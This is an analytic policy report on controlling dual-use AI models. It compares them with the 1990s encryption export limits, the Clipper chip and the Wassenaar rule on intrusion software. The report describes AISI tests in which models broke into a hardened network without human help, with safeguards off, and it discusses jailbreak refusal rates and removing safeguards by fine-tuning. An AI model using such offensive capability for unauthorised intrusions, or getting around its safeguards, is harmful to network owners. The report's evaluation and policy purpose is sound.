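# Governing general-purpose AI models that serve both benign and lethal uses

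## What dual use means and where a control can be placed

A technology is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Finding flaws in software is an example. A company's security team searches its own code for a mistake that would let an outsider in, writes a short program (an exploit) to confirm that the mistake matters, and then fixes it. A criminal does the same work but doesn't fix the mistake. Both can now ask an AI model to find a flaw in some code and write an exploit for it, and their requests may be identical word for word, with nothing to show who owns the code.

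Governments faced this problem earlier with encryption, hacking tools and research on dangerous pathogens. AI adds breadth because a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. The ability to break into networks comes in the same file as the ability to translate contracts, so a rule meant for one can easily affect the other. Governments therefore have to decide where to put a control: on the model itself, the file that contains it, the products that companies build with it or the people who use it.

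In a November 2026 speech, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described how AI can help both defenders and attackers. He credited it with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne also warned that attackers could now exploit flaws that organisations had tolerated for far too long, and do so on a once unimaginable scale.

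### What current models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a practice network called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

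The models started on one machine with a network connection and no login for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account in the research division. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

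AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what the public can do with the released service. The network had automated protection but no security staff monitoring it, one of the standard Windows defences was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A company with staff monitoring its network would probably have done better. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it could each have improved the attack. Models are also improving quickly. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation, which AISI describes as a small, weakly defended network, until April. The same run, at the same price, would also be useful to a security consultant hired to test a company's defences.

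### Weights, online access and distillation

Training a model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells API access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights.

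A developer that keeps a model's weights private can put safeguards between the customer and the model, and can tighten them later. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks, or attempts to trick the model, that seek forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be higher risk. Some jailbreaks still work, so a closed model can still be misused, but the developer can see them happen and respond.

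Releasing the weights ends that arrangement. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the consequences in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can strip out the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), which costs far less than training a model from scratch. They can also run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them. Nobody can recall the file once it is released. For example, the French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

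The same features help honest users. A hospital or bank can use an open-weight model without sending confidential records to another company, and academics can study its internals. NTIA also points to cyber-defence tools that developers made by fine-tuning open models. Developers also have options between open and closed release, such as giving the weights to vetted researchers or widening access in stages.

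Other developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by using its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a strong model, stores the replies and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The original weights never leave their owner's servers, so a rule about the weights doesn't prevent this. The owner can look for odd traffic, such as a group of linked accounts sending enormous numbers of varied prompts. Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper and faster versions, so distillation is itself dual-use, and a ban on it would block legitimate uses too.

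### Four control points

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, divides the AI industry into seven stages, starting with chipmakers and cloud computing companies. The four control points below come later, once a model exists. The example rules are hypothetical.

| Control point | Example rule | What the controller must be able to observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A developer may not release a model that can break into a hardened network unless expert testers fail to defeat its safeguards. | What the model can do when skilled people try to draw it out, before release |
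| Weights | Nobody may send the weights of certain models abroad without a licence. | Where each copy of the file is, and who is able to copy it |
| Application | A company that sells automated break-in testing must confirm that the customer owns the target network. | What the product does, and to whose systems |
| End user | A provider may give unrestricted hacking help only to people whose identity and employer it has checked. | Who is really making the request, and why |

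A rule on the model depends on tests like AISI's, because someone has to choose a level of ability that matters and then measure it. Under OpenAI's voluntary version, a model counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule this out. Some laws avoid measuring ability by using a compute threshold, the number of operations that went into training, as a stand-in. Acting on the model is also blunt. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of detailed knowledge of virology, which could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, so a developer who removes it removes it for both uses.

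Controls on model weights require less judgement about how the model is used, but they require almost perfect security. While the weights are only on one company's servers, the company can log who accesses them. After a single theft or public release, it can no longer observe anything useful.

The seller of an application knows more about how it will be used. A tool for testing corporate networks has a defined purpose, and its seller can ask for proof that the customer owns the network. But the NCSC has found attackers using frameworks that security firms designed for red teaming (attacking a client's systems with permission), as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). An attacker who has an open-weight model and a copy of such a framework does not need to go through the seller.

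Controls on end users come closest to addressing what separates benign from lethal use, which is who is asking and why. They also require the most information. A provider can check a customer's passport, but purpose is much harder to verify. The NCSC attributes part of the recent rise in attacks to illegal resellers of API access, who put a false customer between the provider and the real one. Checking what people do also requires monitoring them, which honest customers may dislike for good reasons.

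### Export law

Many attempts to control dual-use technology rely on export law, which defines dual-use items more narrowly as those with both civilian and military uses. Even this definition is unsettled. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, notes that American policy on pathogen research uses a broader definition that includes harm to public health, crops and the environment. A 2023 US executive order called certain general-purpose models "dual-use foundation models", while the EU AI Act does not apply the term to AI models.

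In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. An item may need an export licence because of what it is or where it will end up.

A list-based control covers any item that meets a published technical description, in this case one on the Commerce Control List. An end-use or end-user control depends on the purpose or the recipient, and BIS can apply it to items that are not on the list. These controls cover work on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) also covers military-intelligence users and certain supercomputers. Lists are simpler to follow because the exporter only has to know its own product. End-use rules suit dual-use goods better in theory, but they work only if the exporter can find out what the customer intends to do with the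 goods.

Under US law, an export can take place entirely inside the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person within it. The law treats such a release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to a visiting French engineer, it has exported that code to France under the law. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. It also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

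These definitions were written for blueprints and programs, and their wording does not make clear whether a file of model weights is more like source code, object code or neither. API access is even harder to classify, because the foreign customer receives the model's answers but never the model itself.

The exclusion for published information matters most for open-weight models. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, the export rules do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. A developer might therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for everyone. CFG notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on dual-use exports, and the EU's regulation also leave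 out software that is generally available to the public. Governments can make exceptions, though. The American exclusion does not cover files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, or some published encryption software.

### Three tests and a formula

Three tests make it possible to compare controls as different as an encryption licence and a chatbot's refusal:

- Enforceability: can the controller detect a breach and do something about it?
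- Cost: what do legitimate users lose, and which research or products never appear?
- Leakage: how many people get the same capability from a product or country that the control does not cover?

*Mapping AI Policy* adds that enforcing a control requires an agency with the legal authority, expertise and budget to act, and that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Even a huge fine is therefore a weak control if nobody can detect the breach.

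A simple formula combines enforceability and leakage:

> share of misuse prevented = (share passing through the control point) × (share of that stopped) × (1 − share of those stopped who switch to a substitute)

Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. Of 100 attempts at misuse, 80 pass through the control point. The control stops 70% of them, which is 56. Half of those 56 people switch to another model that serves them just as well, so the control has prevented 28 attempts:

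> 0.8 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.28

The operator of this control sees a 70% success rate, but the rate for society as a whole is 28%. Making the control perfect would raise society's rate only to 40% if nothing else changed. Removing the substitutes without improving the control would raise it to 56%.

The formula is a simplified way to keep track of the factors. Its terms affect one another, since a stricter control gives people more reason to go elsewhere. It counts every attempt equally, although the most skilled attackers can do the most damage and are probably the best at finding substitutes. Published figures also rarely fit the formula directly. OpenAI's 91.5% is a share of requests, and a person who is refused can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would get through about 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent,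 and a provider can close the account after the second one, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

The loss to benign users needs to be calculated separately, as the number of legitimate users times the share whom the control blocks or delays times the average loss to each. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for help with exploits and 100 of them mean harm. The control in the example prevents 28 misuses. If it also wrongly blocks 5% of the other 9,900 people, it turns away 495 legitimate users. Whether the control is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 28 misuses would have done, so subtracting one count from the other can't settle it.

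In security work, the 495 also matter because some of them are defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). If he is right, a control that slows both sides equally may still leave defenders worse off.

### Marginal risk

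The formula gives the share of misuse that a control prevents, but not how much misuse the model would add without the control. The risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow is called marginal risk.

NTIA used a demanding test for marginal risk in its study of open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and the risk from open models already in circulation. The last comparison applies mainly to proposals to restrict new releases, because a restriction cannot retrieve models that are already out.

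People who accept the definition can still disagree about the baseline. A model that carries out a network attack adds a great deal of risk compared with a search engine, but almost none compared with a similar model that anyone could download last month. The argument for the more recent baseline is that restricting a model with an equally good substitute places the full burden on honest users and prevents very little harm. But this baseline moves with each release, so ten releases in a row could each add a small amount of risk and pass, even though the tenth was far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA recognized this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one.

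There is also disagreement about what to measure. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and it attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal API resellers. But according to Martin, it also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them "no new capability". The marginal risk here would be near zero if measured by what a typical attacker is able to do, but not if measured by the number of attacks.

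Finally, evidence of risk tends to come late. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that it could show neither that restrictions on open weights were warranted nor that they never would be. It warned that proof of a serious risk might arrive only after developers had released the models, when restricting their weights would achieve little.

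## Encryption: export limits and built-in government access, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It hides a company's bids from its competitors and a terrorist's plans from the police equally well. During the 1990s the US government tried to manage this by limiting the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad and by promoting products with a spare key that investigators could obtain. It had largely given up both policies by the end of 2000.

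### Munitions and key length

The United States put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and military radar, because its intelligence agencies read other countries' messages and wanted to keep doing so. The fullest account from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a committee of 16 people, 13 of whom had security clearances. The committee concluded that the controls had two purposes: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government see and influence what companies were building. Because senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more traffic in the long run, it is unfair to judge the controls by whether they stopped encryption from spreading.

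The State Department, which ran the Munitions List, had no deadline for deciding on a licence and did not have to explain a refusal. There were exceptions for products that only checked a user's identity or only protected bank transactions. In 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, the government added one for mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which could move to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods after a single review.

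A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys. A brute-force search tries them one after another. If the attacker can test *r* keys per second, then

> time to try every key = 2^*n* / *r* seconds

and the search takes half that time on average. Each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested about 830,000 keys per second on one $83,000 graphics computer. The formula gives 15 days for a full search of the 40-bit keys and a little under 8 days for an average one. The student broke the message in 8. The table applies the same speed to longer keys.

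| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | about 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years |

The student would have needed 65,536 of these computers, costing $5.4 billion, to search the 56-bit keys in 15 days. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a purpose-built machine for about $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

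The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought the number was probably a political compromise. The arithmetic suggests that no limit would have worked for long. If an intelligence agency can spend 1,000 times as much on code-breaking as a criminal can, it can break keys only about 10 bits longer, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, then in 15 years the criminal will be able to break what the agency can break today. An agency that wants to read traffic in bulk must also spread its budget over many messages, while a thief may need to break only one.

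### A book, a disk and the internet

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used 128-bit keys, far longer than the export limit allowed. Other people put the program on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court decided whether posting a program online counted as exporting it.

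The National Research Council found no formal document explaining whether the export happened when someone uploaded a program or when a foreigner downloaded it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to accept the precaution of keeping the software in a website directory whose name changed every few minutes, and giving the current name in a file with a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only.

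In February 1994, Philip Karn, a network engineer, tested the export rules by asking the State Department to classify *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then submitted a disk with the same code on it, and the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article". He appealed twice within the department, which rejected the second appeal and reaffirmed that the disk was on the Munitions List (U.S. State Department, 1995).

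Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the list. Karn could still argue that the rule violated the First Amendment. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the amendment protected source code as speech, but found that the government was trying to keep encryption away from foreign intelligence targets and had no objection to the ideas on the disk. Such a rule is constitutional if it serves an important purpose and fits that purpose reasonably closely. Karn pointed out that the same ciphers were already available abroad, but Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not second-guess.

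The judge also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. But once one person abroad has made that effort, others can copy the result. In 1997 volunteers in Norway scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of PGP source code, legally exported from the United States as books, and published the working program online.

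### The 1996 transfer and the argument over code as speech

In 1996 the National Research Council's committee recommended that the government gradually relax export controls on encryption but not abolish them, and proposed allowing easy export of encryption up to 56 bits. Late that year President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with a spare key for investigators. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998.

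The Commerce Department normally regulates dual-use goods more lightly than the State Department regulates munitions, but it denied encryption software the usual exceptions for software that was publicly available or already sold by foreign suppliers. Putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Printed code stayed exempt, though the government reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan.

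Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules in a lawsuit he had begun against the State Department in 1995. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to turn any such function into a cipher. The code took up less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function. The State Department still said that he needed a licence to export the code, a set of English instructions and an academic paper about the method. It later dropped the requirement for the paper.

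In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection as speech just because a computer can also run it. Requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts allow only with strict safeguards. Under the export rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day deadline for a decision did not apply if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

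The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs. The government also had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, which might have justified even a prior restraint. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, viewing encryption code as mainly a tool because most people who obtain it want to use it and have no interest in reading it. In Nelson's view, the rules therefore governed conduct, and Bernstein should have challenged only their effect on Bernstein's own work.

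Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case after Commerce ruled that he needed a licence to post four encryption programs on a course website. The printed version of a chapter of his textbook containing encryption code needed no licence. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. National security could outweigh the right to publish, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges had no record on which to decide either question, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

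### The rules of January 2000 and what the courts settled

By then the government had changed the rules. From 14 January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any key length to most private customers abroad after a one-time technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code without a review or a licence if they sent Commerce the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. Knowingly sending code to a few embargoed countries remained illegal. In 2021 Commerce stopped requiring this notice for public source code that uses standard cryptography.

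Karn, in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), reported that he had let his lawsuit end as moot because the new rules gave him practically everything he wanted. He also took comfort that two appeals courts had held source code to be protected speech. But the full Ninth Circuit had withdrawn one of those decisions, a panel opinion, in September 1999 so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rules changed before the rehearing, and the court returned the case to the district judge in April 2000 (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

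Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer assured the judge that researchers collaborating at a conference did not have to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. The judge relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to come back if the government changed its mind.

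In Junger, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech. That is the only appellate holding from these cases that still stands, and it is binding in the circuit's four states. No surviving appellate decision struck down the licensing of encryption software, and none of these cases settled the status of object code. People who argue that the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights can cite Junger, but they would also have to show that its reasoning extends to weights, which nobody can read the way programmers read source code.

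### The Clipper chip

The government had meanwhile tried to avoid the choice between weak encryption and encryption that investigators could not read. Its answer was key escrow, in which a trusted party holds a spare key and releases it to investigators with legal authority. The White House announced the Clipper chip, meant mainly for telephones, in April 1993. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip contained a serial number and its own secret key. Two government agencies each held half of the information needed to rebuild that key, so neither could use it alone.
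2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for that call and scrambled it with a secret cipher called Skipjack.
3. The chip also sent an extra block of data. The block contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key, together with the serial number and a checksum to detect tampering.
4. Investigators with a court order could record the call, read the serial number from the block, collect the two halves from the agencies and recover the key to the call.

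Hardly anyone outside the government wanted to buy phones with the Clipper chip. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone for which American agencies held the keys. Outside experts could not check the chip's secret cipher for flaws. The National Research Council also pointed out that a secret cipher has to stay in hardware, because a skilled opponent can extract it from software. Requiring hardware raised the price and ruled out software, the cheapest way to add encryption to a product.

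Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, reported a more embarrassing problem in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a user could generate random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,536 attempts on average and less than an hour. The user then had strong encryption designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the accepted block contained no information that would help investigators.

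The escrow scheme was also voluntary, so the criminals it targeted could buy other encryption products. The National Research Council's committee thought that the obvious remedy, a ban on encryption without escrow, would be largely unenforceable, because people could encrypt a message with their own software before an approved device encrypted it again, and it can be hard even to prove that a file is encrypted. The committee saw some demand for escrow among businesses that feared losing their keys. Tech Monitor reported that it opposed promoting escrow aggressively but supported pilot projects.

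### *Keys Under Doormats* and Apple

The argument over government access returned when phone makers and messaging companies began to encrypt their customers' data by default. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), 15 computer scientists and security experts, including Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and Blaze, argued that guaranteed access would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s. Modern services often use a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. An access rule would require someone to keep those keys or copies of the messages. It would also make systems more complex, and complex systems have more flaws. The stored keys would attract the best attackers. The group cited the wiretapping of the Greek prime minister and about 100 other people in 2004 and 2005, when intruders took over the interception functions built into a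 phone network's equipment.

They also objected that a company required to provide access for Britain and the United States would have no obvious ground for refusing China. Nobody has explained how one product could satisfy every government without serving the worst of them.

Supporters of access reply that companies already guard dangerous secrets. Apple, for example, holds the keys it uses to mark iPhone software updates as genuine, and a thief could do great harm with them. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a software executive who had testified against the export limits in 1993, proposed that phone makers keep unlocking keys in a similar vault and use them only on phones that the police physically held. Critics answered that a company uses its update keys rarely and under tight control, but would have to unlock phones for thousands of police forces. I find their point about scale persuasive, but it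 does not show that every narrow scheme must fail.

In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple does not hold the keys to most of a customer's cloud backups. The order reportedly covered users anywhere in the world. Apple said it would not build a back door, withdrew the setting from the UK in February and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users. By then, British customers had lost a protection that Apple still offered elsewhere, and there was no public evidence that the police had gained the access demanded in the first order.

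### Did the export limits work?

Critics of the export limits pointed to the number of encryption products made abroad. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) listed 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. One co-author worked for Network Associates, which sold PGP and wanted the limits lifted. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) listed 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 products from outside the United States. Schneier, who wrote the textbook at issue in Karn's lawsuit, was a prominent opponent of government access.

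The surveys show that a determined buyer could find a substitute, but they provide much less evidence of how many people did or how good the substitutes were. A National Research Council committee examined brochures for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average. Most of the foreign products were also separate security programs, which are less convenient than encryption built into a word processor or browser. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

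The security agencies' case was strongest for ordinary foreign traffic. Most people used whatever protection came with their software, and American companies made most of that software. By limiting what those companies shipped, the government could keep much of this traffic readable, though it could not stop anyone who was determined to hide. The committee agreed that the limits had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad, but it added that few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so indifference probably explained part of the slow uptake. The limits did not affect the ciphers that the major powers designed for themselves.

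Under the formula for misuse prevented, the limits worked on careless targets and hardly at all on the most capable ones. The delay probably gave the agencies several more years of readable messages from smaller governments, companies and criminals, and time to develop other methods. That could have been very valuable, but nobody can check from public records because the agencies do not publish what they learned from those messages.

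### What the limits cost

Trade associations supplied most of the estimates of lost business. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993. The Business Software Alliance estimated that $6–9 billion in annual revenue was at risk that year, and the Computer Systems Policy Project predicted that $30–60 billion in sales of computer systems would be at risk in 2000. All three represented companies that wanted to export more, and revenue at risk is not necessarily lost. Security officials thought the claims of lost sales were considerably overstated. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year.

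Its individual examples are more informative. Netscape offered a version of its browser with weak encryption for download, because foreigners could reach the site, and sold a stronger version in shops. Most Americans downloaded the weaker one, so the export limits reduced security within the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the committee that export controls may have slowed the sale of encryption in the United States. One company asked for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials described approval as a rubber stamp, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

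Some of the damage appeared long after the rules had gone. The conditions for easy export had also limited one type of public key, used to set up a secure connection, to 512 bits. A key of this type and length is weak because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key, so its length is not comparable with those in the table above. Browsers and websites kept the weak option so that they could communicate with older export versions, and many still had it in 2015.

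In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that Beurdouche and colleagues describe in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could request an export-grade key from the site, and a flaw in many browsers made them accept it. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key, including the NSA's public site.

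Two months later, Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Many sites relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Neither group showed that criminals had used these attacks, but both weaknesses put people at risk who had been children, or not yet born, when the government set the limit.

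### How far the comparison with AI goes

A file of model weights is as easy to carry across a border as Karn's disk, and one copy abroad is enough to make more. AI rules also use numerical thresholds, as the encryption rules did, but training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Key length was a better measure because it determined how long a brute-force search would take, which was what the agencies cared about. Even so, a badly chosen key length remained in the world's browsers for 15 years after the limit was repealed, and companies may likewise build systems around a compute threshold that outlast the rule.

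One doctoral student wrote Snuffle, and anyone who understood the published mathematics could have written something similar. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes a large company and many specialised chips, so a government can identify most of the organisations able to do it. This makes early control more practical than it was for encryption, but the advantage shrinks once the weights are leaked or published, or competitors distil the model.

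AI companies can also sell access without handing over the product. An encryption company in 1996 had to give the customer the program, and then had no control over how the customer used it. The Clipper chip was an attempt to keep some control over a device after its sale. A company that hosts a closed model keeps far more control, but it can also read what its customers send. That creates the kind of concentrated target that *Keys Under Doormats* warned about.

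The comparison with AI is weakest on harm. Encryption mainly protects people. Criminals use it to hide, and extortionists use it to lock victims' files, but a weaker cipher directly exposes honest users to thieves and spies. That was the strongest argument against the export limits, and it applies only partly to AI. A model that can break into a hardened network is useful for attack as well as defense, so withholding it can make other people safer, even if it leaves defenders somewhat worse off.

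## Hacking tools: the Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that keeps common export control lists of weapons and dual-use goods, added two kinds of surveillance product to its dual-use list. One entry dealt with "intrusion software", which gets past the defences of a computer or phone. The other dealt with systems that tap the main internet lines of a city or country and search the traffic for particular people.

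The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War group that had controlled exports to the Eastern bloc. Its *About Us* page lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members. Members make the Arrangement's decisions by consensus and in confidence, but each decides for itself whether to grant an export licence.

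The lists also have no legal force until a country puts them into its own law, and the delay varies. According to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), the EU did not adopt the 2010 changes to the international lists until April 2012. Israel's law refers to the Wassenaar lists "as periodically updated", so new entries apply there at once. Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies are based, therefore had the new controls before most Wassenaar members did.

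France and the United Kingdom made the proposals, according to Learn Export Compliance. WTTL (2013), a trade newsletter, traced them to the discovery that European firms had supplied internet monitoring systems to Muammar Gadhafi's government in Libya. Two other European products, Hacking Team's Remote Control System and Gamma International's FinFisher, could take over individual devices. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* notes that police had legitimate uses for both and cites reports that Ethiopia's government had used European hacking kits to spy on people living in the United States and Britain.

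### What the definition covered

The US government published the full definition in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It has two parts, and a program must meet both:

> intrusion software = (avoids monitoring tools *or* defeats protective measures) *and* (takes or changes data *or* makes a program run outside instructions)

To count as intrusion software, a program must be "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. Monitoring tools include antivirus software. Protective measures include sandboxes, which keep one program away from the rest of the device. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment.

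Spyware fits this definition, and so does much of what security researchers write. A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw in Windows is real often writes an exploit that only opens the Calculator. That exploit still fits the definition because it makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The definition describes a technique and applies whether or not the computer's owner agreed to its use. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that the definition implicitly brought software flaws and exploits under export law, which had not regulated them before.

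The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. Controlling it would also have treated anyone who carried an infected phone abroad as an exporter. Instead, they controlled the related equipment, software and know-how, and revised those entries in 2017.

| Item | 2013 text | Text since December 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An exploit, or spyware on a victim's phone | Not covered | Not covered |
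| The system that creates, sends or directs it | Covered, along with anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software | Covered if specially designed for "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| Unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software | Covered | Covered, unless people share it to fix a flaw or respond to an attack |
| Ordinary software updaters | No exclusion | Excluded if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update |

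### Why reporting a flaw could need a licence

Suppose that a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a German company:

1. The researcher writes an exploit to show that the flaw matters. The exploit is intrusion software, so sending it to Germany needs no licence.
2. The company's engineers ask how the exploit gets past the router's protections, because they want to block similar attacks as well.
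3. The researcher writes an explanation. This could count as know-how for developing intrusion software, and emailing it to Germany is an export.
4. The researcher could avoid the licence by publishing the explanation, since export law does not cover published information. Criminals would then receive it at the same time as the manufacturer.

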